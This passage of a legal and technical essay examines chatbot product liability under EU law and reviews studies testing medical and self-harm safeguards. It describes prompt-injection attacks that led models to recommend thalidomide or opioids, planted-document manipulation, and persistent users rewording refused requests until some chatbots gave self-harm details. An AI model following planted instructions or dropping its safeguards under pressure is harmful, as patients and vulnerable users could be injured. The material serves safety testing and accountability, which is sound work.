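For a chatbot, disclosure could cover the system prompt, the retrieved pages and the logs, but the maker must disclose only evidence it has. If an operator never kept a log, the presumption may not apply unless another law required the operator to keep one. The Directive therefore gives careless record-keepers a weaker incentive to improve than it first appears to.

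A maker can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew, so this defense looks weak for an attack as widely documented as prompt injection. A maker also remains liable for defects caused by software under its control, including a lack of updates needed for safety. In a European case, a company that had closed a report like Mindgard's without fixing the flaw would have difficulty defending itself.

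The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to property or personal data. A business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). Some lawmakers want broader rules. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Parliament's centrist parties were split in October over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). This dispute matters less to someone a chatbot has physically injured, because the Directive already gives them a claim.

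### The outsider and the user under Article 13

Suppose a stranger plants a false statement about a dose on a web page, the pharmacy's chatbot repeats it, and a customer falls ill. Under Article 13 of the Directive, a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. A recital gives nearly the same example, of a third party exploiting a security vulnerability. The pharmacy would owe the customer the full sum and could try to recover it from the stranger, if the stranger could be found. But the customer must first prove the defect by showing that the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and one successful attack is not enough to show that.

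If the customer had obtained the same false dose through a jailbreak, they could receive less compensation or none. Article 13 allows a court to reduce or remove the maker's liability when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage.

A jailbreak is not automatically a fault. The recital's example is a person who negligently fails to install a safety update. A customer who disguises a question to avoid waiting for the pharmacist has arguably been negligent too. It is much harder to call a person in a suicidal crisis negligent for rephrasing a question once, and the Directive does not define fault for such cases. The user's conduct can affect both whether the use was foreseeable and whether the award is reduced. A maker will argue both points, but neither argument is convincing when the user did exactly what the safeguard was meant to withstand.

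The position is different when the person who manipulates the chatbot is not the person hurt. If a parent talks a chatbot past its refusal and gives a child the wrong dose of medicine, the child is the injured person and the parent appears to be a third party. If so, the parent's conduct would not reduce the child's compensation. An operator who writes a hostile system prompt cannot rely on the third-party rule, because anyone who puts their own name on a product counts as its manufacturer.

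### The duty before anyone is hurt

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, applies before anyone is injured, whereas the Directive compensates people afterward. The Regulation allows only safe products on the market and requires manufacturers to analyze the risks internally, document the product and keep that file for ten years. A chatbot's manufacturer could sensibly begin the file with a list of everyone who can add text to what the chatbot reads.

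When the nature of a product requires it, a safety assessment under the Regulation must consider whether the product's cybersecurity protects it from outside interference that could make it unsafe. This expressly includes interference by malicious third parties, which closely describes a web page with hidden instructions. The description fits a user's jailbreak less well, but the assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable use and the risks to vulnerable consumers. If a maker breaks a mandatory rule under the Regulation and someone then suffers the kind of injury the rule was meant to prevent, a court applying the Directive presumes that the product was defective.

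Lawyers disagree about whether the Regulation covers chatbots. It defines a product as "any item" and does not mention software. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the general product safety regulation to software*, the general view was that software counted only as part of a physical product, until the European Commission took a broader view in November 2024. The Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) now list chatbots among the products covered and include risks to mental health. These guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) called the inclusion of pure software questionable given the Regulation's legislative history. A developer would be unwise to rely on that doubt, since the authorities enforcing the Regulation are likely to start from the Commission's view.

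The Regulation also does not apply to risks already covered by a more specific EU law, such as the rules on medical devices or the AI Act.

### Product, service or speech

The argument about software is part of a wider dispute over whether a chatbot is a product at all. A chatbot looks like a service when the company runs it on its own servers, because the company hands over no object and can change the system overnight. People who sue over a bad service usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the provider acted unreasonably. But a chatbot is a weak match for a service like a pharmacist's, because its maker supplies one standard design to everyone rather than exercising judgment in each case. The European Union has settled much of this by treating software as a product even when customers reach it through the cloud, although services as such remain outside the Directive.

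The objection that a chatbot's answers are speech is more serious. The Directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the contents of an e-book. In the American case *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court likewise refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a mushroom encyclopedia after two people relied on it and became critically ill. The court's reasons included a fear of discouraging people from publishing. A chatbot's harm also comes through words, and in the United States, its maker can also argue that the First Amendment protects those words.

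When someone has manipulated the chatbot, though, a court can examine the design without judging any idea. It can ask why a stranger's web page could override the pharmacy's instructions, or why no separate program checked the answer, and neither question depends on the page's content about hay fever. The speech objection is much stronger when nobody has manipulated the chatbot and it repeats a mistaken opinion from a respectable source. American judges have begun to deal with this question in chatbot cases, while European courts have yet to apply the new Directive to a chatbot case.

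Even if the maker wins this argument, the injured person can still sue for negligence, because the Directive leaves such national claims intact. The outcome mostly affects how hard the case is to prove.

### What reasonable resistance could look like

Makers also object that no software resists every attack, and David C's doubts about prompt injection support them, but the law requires only reasonable resistance. The Supreme Court of California stressed that its tests do not make a manufacturer the insurer of every injury, and the European Union accepts the minimum risks compatible with a product's use. Neither the Directive nor the Regulation treats a product as defective or dangerous merely because a safer one exists. Two American packaging rules show how regulators have defined reasonable resistance for physical products. Neither rule applies to chatbots, so they are useful only as comparisons.

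In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. Although the poisoner was an outsider, the government changed what it required of manufacturers. Within weeks, the US Food and Drug Administration issued a packaging rule for most over-the-counter medicines (FDA, 1998). The packaging had to give consumers visible evidence of any tampering (FDA, 1994). The current definition, quoted in Healthcare Packaging's *What does tamper-evident mean?*, requires an indicator or barrier that "can reasonably be expected" to provide that evidence. In 1998, the agency changed the label term from "tamper resistant" to "tamper evident", as Packaging Network's *FDA Amends Regs on 'Tamper-Resistant' Packaging* (1998) reported. The newer term is more accurate because a seal can reveal tampering but may not prevent it.

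A chatbot could have something like a tamper-evident seal if it showed its sources or flagged pages that contain instructions aimed at AI systems. Unlike a broken seal, hidden text in a normal-looking page isn't visible to the customer, so the operator's software would have to do most of the inspecting.

The standard for child-resistant caps comes closer to being measurable. eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2026), the online edition of the federal rules, requires such packaging to be significantly difficult for children under five to open and not difficult for normal adults, but it need not keep every child out. Testers give the package to groups of 50 children aged about three and a half to just over four. At least 85% of the children must fail to open it before anyone shows them how, and at least 80% must still fail after a demonstration. If no more than three of the first 50 open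 it within five minutes, and no more than five within the full ten, the package passes at once. If the result is unclear, the testers bring in more groups, up to a total of 200 children.

The same package must also pass a test with adults. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC) *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 90% of adults must be able to open it within five minutes and, if it recloses, properly secure another within one minute. The panel once consisted of people aged 18 to 45, but in 1995 the commission replaced them with 100 people aged 50 to 70 (CPSC, *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances*, 1995). That change made the test more realistic, because a cap that older people cannot open keeps them from their own medicine.

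A standard for chatbots could copy this structure by requiring a product to pass two tests, one measuring how often people obtain dangerous advice and the other measuring over-refusal. It should also copy the demonstration by having some testers start from published jailbreaks instead of their own ideas, since people share jailbreaks online. The CPSC also requires the company that fills the package, not the maker of the empty bottle, to certify it, and recommends new tests when the packaging changes or complaints come in. Similarly, an operator would have to test its finished chatbot, and retest it after changing the model, even if the developer had tested the model alone.

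The same percentages should not apply to chatbots. A cap that stops 85% of children is not the only barrier, because an adult may also put the bottle on a high shelf. A person alone with a chatbot may have no other barrier. The cap's test also ends after ten minutes, while a chatbot user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, about 63% of people who tried a hundred times would succeed at least once. A pass rate for a chatbot therefore means little unless the standard also specifies the number of attempts and the testers' skill.

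Passing such a test would help a maker in court but would not guarantee a win, because a California jury can still find, with hindsight, that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. In *Barker*, the court left open whether a product with a substantial risk of harm could be defective even when no safer design was feasible. If nobody can make a health chatbot safe enough for some uses, that may be a reason not to sell it for those uses.

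## Testing whether manipulation changes medical advice

To find out whether manipulation changes a chatbot's medical advice, a tester asks the same question with and without the manipulation and compares the answers.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, the South Korean researchers Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind. Its design and its weaknesses are both useful to anyone planning a similar test. The researchers held 216 simulated conversations between a patient and three small commercial models. Half of the conversations contained hidden text promoting an unsafe treatment. The models recommended that treatment in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations and in 4 of the 108 controls.

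### Choosing the scenarios

Each scenario needs a patient, a question and a specific bad answer to check for. Lee and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios. In the mildest, the hidden text promoted red ginseng, a herbal remedy, to patients with diabetes or high blood pressure, who might then delay proper treatment. In others, it promoted the opioid oxycodone for a cough or a headache, and in one of the worst, it promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Specifying the bad answer in advance makes scoring easier, but the test will miss any harm the testers didn't anticipate.

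The tester also has to decide who does the manipulating. Modi and colleagues rewrote the system prompt, as a hostile operator could, whereas Lee and colleagues had software add text to the patient's message. In the milder scenarios, the added text used the patient's details to make a poor treatment sound reasonable, and in the most dangerous ones it cited invented research or guidelines.

Many tests of this kind use situations that would rarely come up in a clinic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that only 11 used questions a practicing clinician might plausibly ask. It rated 19 as unrealistic, 15 of them because the test depended on deceptive intent. Those 15 include Clusmann and colleagues' experiment with instructions hidden in medical images, and what appears to be an earlier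 version of the Korean study.

This criticism is fair if a hospital wants to know how a model will perform on a normal working day. It is much weaker for consumer protection, because people who plant text do intend to deceive. Chang and colleagues themselves recommend using both kinds of test. A scenario is realistic enough for a consumer product if someone on the assessor's list of possible manipulators could do what the tester did and would have a reason to.

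Some realistic manipulations need no technical skill. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), simulated patients hid a crisis behind a minor complaint, invented symptoms or pressed for a drug that was unsafe for them. The scenarios were designed to cover 21 risks that experts had agreed on. Before extra training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite underestimated the urgency in 30.5% of the scenarios.

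Testers can also start from mistakes that chatbots have already made. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries, records a case in which ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease. A tester could build a scenario around that error and see whether manipulation makes it more common.

### Having clinicians grade the harm

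Five board-certified clinicians discussed the Korean team's scenarios and sorted them into three levels of harm. They considered how serious the consequences would be, whether the harm could be reversed and whether regulators warn against the treatment. They rated three scenarios as moderate, four as high and five as extremely high.

The published results do not fit this list. Each scenario ran nine times, three on each of three models, so the five extremely high-harm scenarios should account for 45 manipulated conversations and the four high-harm ones for 36. The paper reports 33 successes out of 36 for extremely high harm and 42 out of 45 for high harm, so the two labels appear to be swapped. The paper's account of the failures supports this, because three of the six failed attempts involved thalidomide and the other three appear to involve oxycodone for coughs, which the clinicians rated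 as high harm.

If so, the success rate in the worst scenarios was 93.3%, not 91.7%. The difference is trivial, but the paper's abstract gives 91.7%, and later work repeats that figure, including *What the model knows but does not say* (2026). An expert witness who quotes 91.7% in court should be ready to explain where it comes from.

A more important limitation is that the clinicians graded scenarios rather than individual answers. A hesitant mention of a drug and a firm instruction to take it would both receive the scenario's grade. Grading each answer is better but harder, because clinicians often disagree about safety. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, agreement on safety was 0.44 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians in that study agreed more on the other qualities they rated.

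Asking graders a narrower question helps. In *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026), two physicians judged whether each answer gave a patient usable guidance for treating a serious condition without a doctor, and their agreement was 0.86 on a similar scale. Testers should therefore define harm in writing before they start and have at least two clinicians grade each answer without knowing whether it came from a manipulated conversation.

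### Comparing the manipulated and control conversations

Each of the Korean team's conversations had six stages: the patient's complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety, and follow-up advice. The software added the hidden text at the third stage. The control conversations followed the same script without the hidden text.

The researchers had decided to judge whether an attack succeeded by the fourth answer, which gave the main recommendation. Without such a rule, a tester could search the whole conversation for its worst sentence and judge the attack by that. The researchers then checked the sixth answer to see whether the chatbot still gave the bad advice after the patient asked about safety.

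| Model | Unsafe main recommendation | Unsafe advice at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (Google) | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 | 75 of 108 |

Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times and withdrew bad advice more often than the other two models. But a patient who gets a clear recommendation at the fourth stage may close the chat and act on it before seeing any correction, so the rate of bad recommendations at that stage is a better measure of danger than the rate of later corrections.

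The opioid scenarios show most clearly why the controls matter. By the end of the conversation, 18 of the 36 manipulated dialogues still contained an inappropriate opioid recommendation, but 10 of the 36 controls contained a milder one. Without the controls, a tester would have attributed all 18 to the manipulation, when it probably accounted for about eight. For the main recommendation, the paper reports four failures among all the controls but only one in its breakdown by scenario. The discrepancy is unexplained, but even four failures are too few to undermine the main result.

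### An attacker who already controls the browser

Small models are usually easier to manipulate, so in October 2025 the team repeated the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. This time the hidden text arrived with the patient's first message. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the models recommended it in the 15 control runs.

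This experiment assumed that the attacker controlled the patient's browser, for example through a malicious extension that alters messages before they leave the computer. But an attacker who controls the browser doesn't need to fool the model, because they could change the answer on the patient's screen. The chatbot's maker can do very little about this, and a court would probably not call a chatbot defective because malicious software on the customer's computer had rewritten the messages.

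Lee and colleagues reply that similar text could arrive through a plug-in, a web search or a document, as other researchers have shown. The model's resistance to such text matters in those cases, because an outsider who can only edit a web page has to influence the model to reach the patient. But the study did not test those routes. In both experiments, the hidden text was part of the patient's message, which a model has good reason to follow. A model might treat the same words differently in a retrieved leaflet.

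The study therefore provides good evidence that these models rarely detected false medical claims in a user's message. There is almost no evidence in it about how often an outsider could get such claims into a model's input, or whether a pharmacy's own filter would catch the resulting answer.

### How many runs are enough

The attack succeeded in all five attempts against GPT-5, but with so few attempts, the true success rate in this scenario could be anywhere from about 48% to 100% (the 95% confidence interval). An attack that worked 48% of the time would still succeed five times in a row in about 2.5% of such experiments (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025), and the interval excludes only rates that would make the result rarer than that. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with four successes in five attempts, the interval is about 28% to 99%, so the experiment can't show that Claude resisted better than the other models.

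Five runs can still show that the manipulation had *some* effect. GPT-5 gave bad answers in all five conversations with the hidden text and in none of the five controls. If the text made no difference and five of the ten conversations would have gone wrong anyway, all five would fall in the manipulated group by chance only once in 252 times.

A maker usually has the harder task of proving that manipulation seldom works. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 300 runs all end safely is 0.99 to the power of 300, or just under 5%. So a tester who sees no failures in about 300 runs can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. When at least 30 or so runs produce no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about three divided by the number of runs.

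| Runs without a single failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one run fails, the tester needs about 473 runs in total to support the same claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The tester should also set the number of runs beforehand, because a company that stops testing once the figures look good will overstate how safe its product is.

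These calculations assume that the runs are independent and represent the situations the claim covers. Running one question about hay fever tablets 300 times provides no evidence about antidepressants. The Korean team's 108 manipulated conversations came from only 12 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence about a new scenario than conversations from 108 different scenarios would be. Repetition adds even less when the tester turns off the randomness in a model's answers, because the same words will then usually produce the same reply. Jamil and Schmitt reduced the randomness as far as each model allowed, but they ran 500 different scenarios once on each model, which is a better use of 500 runs than repeating a few scenarios.

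### When an attack succeeds without serious harm

A test that only counts successful attacks would score a planted promotion for honey lozenges the same as a dangerous instruction about a medicine. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), a different Korean team, tried to distinguish the two with *MPIB*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models).

About 87% of MPIB's 9,697 items are ordinary or borderline medical questions with no attack, which can show whether a safeguard makes a model refuse legitimate questions. The other items contain manipulation, 644 in the user's question and 582 in a document supplied with the question. Another language model rated each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic).

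The benchmark derives two figures from that scale. The *attack success rate* is the share of manipulated questions whose answers score at least 2. The *clinical harm event rate* is the share whose answers score at least 3, meaning that serious harm is likely. The two rates can differ widely. In tests that used planted documents to manipulate Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B model, the attack success rate was 59.4% and the clinical harm event rate was 1.6%.

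Lee, Jang and Choi explain that models often adopted the planted document's framing or cited it without recommending anything dangerous. Stronger models in particular seemed to know enough medicine to avoid the worst errors. The gap between complying and giving dangerous advice was smaller for direct requests, because they demanded a concrete decision about treatment or urgency, and a model that complied was unlikely to be only slightly wrong.

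But part of the gap comes from how the two rates are defined. Both use the same severity scale with different cutoffs, so the harm rate can never exceed the attack success rate. MPIB's attack success rate also doesn't really measure whether the chatbot obeyed the attacker. A chatbot that obeyed the lozenge company would probably score 0, so the attack would count as a failure. A better test would record separately whether the model followed the attacker and how much harm its answer could do.

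*What the model knows but does not say* cites MPIB to argue that testers should measure the risk to patients as well as whether the chatbot obeys the manipulation. This is sensible for deciding whether a product is safe to sell today, but a developer should still treat a successful manipulation as a warning, even if it causes no harm.

### Direct requests and planted documents

MPIB's introduction reports that planted documents caused several times more serious harm than direct requests in high-risk categories. Its main results table shows the opposite for every model. Without any defense, direct requests produced serious harm in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, and planted documents in 2% to 64%. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, from Meta, the rates were 86.6% and 37.5%. (The table also lists 13 models, although the text counts 12.)

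This doesn't show which method is more dangerous, because the two sets started from different questions. The direct requests came from medical exam questions, which typically describe a patient who needs a decision. The planted documents accompanied questions about research papers, where a wrong answer is less likely to injure anyone. A fair comparison would test both methods with the same false claim about the same patient.

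The planted-document figures also apply only when the product has already retrieved the document. To estimate the risk to a real customer, an operator would have to multiply the harm rate by the chance of retrieving such a document. That chance may be close to zero for a pharmacy chatbot that searches only the pharmacy's own leaflets, but it could be much higher for a chatbot that searches the whole web.

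MPIB has other limitations. The results table gives no harm rate for the same questions without manipulation, so some of the weaker models might have answered dangerously anyway. The percentages are consistent with only 67 direct and 64 planted test cases, which would make that 1.6% a single answer. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, was also used to build the benchmark and was one of the models tested. In comparisons with human experts, it caught 75% of the most severe cases in one set of 150 answers and 91% in another, so it probably missed some of the worst answers in the main test too.

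The benchmark's defenses achieved fairly little:

- **Rewriting the user's message.** A small model removed suspicious instructions from the question before the main model read it. Serious harm from direct requests fell for all 13 models, by between 3 and 18 percentage points, but it never fell below 50%.
- **Telling the model to rank its system prompt above retrieved documents.** For Qwen-2.5-72B, serious harm from planted documents fell from 7.8% to 1.6%. That is probably a drop from five cases to one, which could be chance. For the smaller version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, the same instruction *raised* serious harm from direct requests from 88.1% to 100%.
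- **Cleaning the retrieved documents.** This reduced serious harm from planted documents for eight models, made no difference for three and increased it for two.
- **Combining the message rewriting and document cleaning.** For the medical model Meditron-70B, serious harm from planted documents fell from 53.1% to 37.5%, but wrongful refusals of legitimate questions rose from 16.0% to 33.6%.

The results for these defenses show why a developer has to test a safeguard on the model it will protect. The team intended the defenses as simple reference versions, so a commercial filter could perform differently.

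### The baseline without manipulation

After an injury, the maker of a chatbot may argue that it made an ordinary mistake. To assess that argument, a court needs to know how often the chatbot gives unsafe answers when nobody manipulates it.

The best-known figures, now two years old, come from *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025). The study put 222 everyday questions to four public chatbots in late 2024, and physicians assessed the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They rated 5.0% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as unsafe, compared with 13.1% of those from Llama and 13.5% of those from GPT-4o. Several chatbots recommended giving water to infants, which can be fatal. Only one physician assessed each answer, which is a weakness because clinicians often disagree about safety.

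These rates are not comparable with the 3.7% of control conversations that failed in the Korean study, because the two studies counted different things. Draelos and colleagues counted any element that could harm a patient who acted on it, while the Korean team counted only unsafe treatment recommendations in its own 12 scenarios. Neither study's results can serve as the baseline for a third test, so each test needs its own controls.

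*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* provides a more recent baseline, from a tool for clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators judged that 7.8% of the tool's responses contained potentially harmful recommendations, including 2.5% that raised major safety concerns. Clinicians appeared to follow 25 of these 115 responses fully and 42 partly. If trained professionals act at least partly on more than half of the bad advice they receive, patients on their own are unlikely to do better. This finding also weakens Doctronic's assurance that a physician will catch its chatbot's prescribing errors.

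### Tests on newer models

Developers often point out that they have since replaced the models tested in studies like the Korean team's. That is a reasonable objection to any particular percentage, but tests on models from the first half of 2026 still found large effects.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 model setups nearly 11,000 multiple-choice medical questions, with and without a misleading statement. It counted an attack as successful only if a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which excludes most ordinary mistakes. On average, attacks succeeded in 51.5% of cases. High accuracy on the original questions offered little protection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.5% of them correctly but changed 65.0% of those correct answers to wrong ones, while GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower, at 81.3%, and changed only 36.1%.

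False claims succeeded 69.5% of the time when presented as official guidance or clinical documents, compared with 18.5% when presented as the patient's own belief. This fits Mindgard's finding that Doctronic's chatbot accepted notices from a nonexistent medical authority. The false claims' average success rate fell to 18.7% when the models saw a true statement supporting the right answer alongside false ones supporting every wrong answer. That suggests retrieving several independent sources could help, although an attacker might plant text in more than one.

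As in MPIB, not every wrong answer could cause serious harm. Clinicians and other medical reviewers examined the responses in 89 cases and found that 34 were wrong in a way that could cause serious harm, while another 41 were wrong with low or moderate potential for harm. Real patients don't include a list of possible answers with their questions, so these rates may not apply to ordinary conversations.

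Jamil and Schmitt tested something closer to an ordinary conversation. In each of their 500 scenarios, a user describes a serious condition, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice, then asks twice more in different ways. The follow-up questions are written in advance, so they don't adapt to the model's replies. Across eight models, 26.4% of first answers were unsafe, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. Among conversations that began with a safe answer, the share that later included an unsafe one ranged from 24.4% for xAI's Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

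The judge was again a language model, but this time two physicians checked 400 of the conversations. They found slightly more unsafe conversations than the judge had, so the judge probably didn't inflate the headline figure. The definition of "unsafe" is a bigger problem, because an answer counts as unsafe if it gives usable guidance for the user's plan, even if a doctor would have prescribed the same medicine. The study therefore measures whether a model maintains a boundary and can't show how many patients would be injured.

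The choice of test can change which product looks safer. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Grok 4.3 on the 1,100 high-risk questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), giving unsafe responses 7.8% of the time compared with Grok's 8.7%. But in Jamil and Schmitt's conversations, DeepSeek gave at least one unsafe answer in 86.6% of cases, and Grok did so in 35.6%.

Jamil and Schmitt tested eight models, all dating from before August 2026, without an operator's system prompt. When they reran the experiment with standardized settings, several rates changed, especially Grok 4.3's. A buyer therefore can't apply a failure rate from any of these studies to a pharmacy's chatbot, which may use a newer model and has its own instructions, sources and filters.

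## Testing whether self-harm safeguards survive a persistent user

The tests of medical advice look for a wrong answer, and many assume that an attacker caused it. A test of self-harm safeguards has to imitate a user who may be in danger themselves, gets a hotline number, and then asks again in different words, perhaps an hour later.

The danger can also build up during a conversation. A request that is harmless as an opening message can be alarming after forty messages about hopelessness, and a test that sends only one message per conversation will miss it. A refusal can contain nothing harmful and still fail the user, as when someone writes that they want to die and gets back one sentence declining to discuss it. Each conversation therefore needs separate scores for harmful content and for support.

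| | Suitable support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful content | The safeguard worked | A bare refusal, or a friendly chat that misses the crisis |
| Harmful content | A hotline number followed by dangerous detail | The worst outcome |

### Stated intent, then a new reason for asking

Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested whether a chatbot's first refusal lasts. They wrote two scripts of about ten messages each, one on self-harm and one on suicide, and tried them on six systems: ChatGPT (paid and free versions), Perplexity, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Pi. Each script opened by asking directly for help with the act. Later messages gave the request a more acceptable purpose, but the user never took back the original intent.

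Paid ChatGPT and Perplexity failed on both scripts, Gemini and Claude failed only on self-harm, and free ChatGPT and Pi passed both. A practicing doctor reviewed the information and confirmed that it could contribute to a death. The systems usually began by declining and pointing the user to help. Those that failed did so a few messages later, when they accepted the user's new reason for asking and disregarded the intent the user had already stated. A pharmacist who had just heard a customer talk about suicide would not disregard it just because the customer then gave another reason for asking.

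The results are too rough to rank the systems. Claude counts as a failure on self-harm, although its answers stayed general and named no methods. The paper's introduction says that five of the six systems failed at least one script, but the results table shows four. Schoene and Canca also adjusted the wording for some systems, stopped testing others early and reported no repeat runs. Their test shows that these failures can happen, but not how often.

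They propose that a disclosure of imminent danger should trigger a protection that the user can't simply talk the chatbot out of, and they ask what, if anything, should switch it off. A permanent lock would protect a persistent user in crisis, but it would also shut out a student who typed something flippant or a person in recovery who wants to discuss the past. Users might also stop being candid if they learned that candor locks the chatbot. A protection that expires, or that relaxes only after the chatbot has asked about the person's safety, seems easier to defend than a permanent lock or no lock at all.

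OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models in this study. Later tests have used other scripts, so they can show whether persistence still gets past safeguards in general, but not whether the companies fixed these particular failures.

### Six kinds of crisis, one message at a time

In *Between Help and Harm*, a 2026 audit in *JMIR Mental Health*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues tested far more situations but did not test what happens when a user persists. They collected 2,046 messages from counseling transcripts, support forums and artificial conversations. A language model sorted the messages into six categories of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking) or marked them as no crisis. Five models then answered each message three times, and a language model scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to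 5 (fully appropriate).

| Model | Mean score | Harmful answers, all messages | Harmful answers, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 4.94 | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

The overall rates look reassuring partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. The chatbots did worst on messages about self-harm and second worst on those about suicidal thoughts. In the second group, Grok gave harmful answers 6.40% of the time and GPT-5 nano 0.35%.

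GPT-4o mini had the lowest mean score but the second-lowest overall rate of harmful answers. It often replied with an apology, a statement that it couldn't provide the help the user needed, and a suggestion to see a professional. Such replies typically scored 3, and more than a quarter of its answers about suicidal thoughts fell in the middle of the scale. A test that counted only harmful content would have ranked GPT-4o mini above DeepSeek. Harmful answers from Grok and Llama tended to open with a short caution and then give detailed instructions, so a grader who checked only for a warning would have passed them.

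All five models had trouble with indirect questions, in which a person asks for information without mentioning their own distress. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models could answer such a question neutrally even when they could label the same message as a crisis, so recognizing a crisis is of little use unless it changes the answer.

GPT-4o mini sorted the messages and scored the answers of all five models tested, including its own. It gave its own answers the lowest mean score, which reduces the usual concern about a model grading itself. Its scores fell within one point of the human experts' 84% of the time, less often than the two experts came within one point of each other (95%). The larger limitation is that each model saw one message with no earlier conversation, so a low rate here is little evidence of how a model would answer a user's fortieth message.

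### Researchers posing as teenagers

Campaign groups have come closer to testing persistence. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three 13-year-olds and focused on mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. They held conversations of up to two hours, guided by 20 set prompts. Education Week (2025) reported that 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful, and that ChatGPT followed up 47% of the harmful ones by encouraging more harmful behavior. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found a pattern of warnings followed by detailed, personalized plans.

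The 53% figure comes from 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, which would be about 20 runs of each, and it combines drugs and dieting with self-harm, so it does not mean that half of teenagers' conversations go wrong. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* quotes OpenAI's answer that conversations can start out harmless and "shift into more sensitive territory", which accurately describes the problem but does not excuse it.

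The most thorough outside test of a current product is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on media and technology. The product, also called ChatGPT for Teens, is a set of protections that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. In October it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

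Despite the rating, ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm, even when one of the testers' personas, a 13-year-old with a history of hurting herself, kept rewording a refused request to sound innocent. This is the closest thing to a retest of Schoene and Canca's finding. The result was much better, but both the model and the protections were different.

ChatGPT did worse at referring users to help. Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT answered 74% of those prompts with a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource. For suicide and self-harm alone, the share was 88%, still below the group's 95% threshold.

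| Share of answers that warranted a crisis resource | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave a hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a hotline (suicide and self-harm only) | 88% | 77% |

The drop from 77% to 74% is about six answers and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline mentions is larger, but Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be the cause. Before the launch, nearly every answer to these prompts included a question, usually to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterward only 13% did. In one conversation, a tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory,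 although it still recommended talking to an adult.

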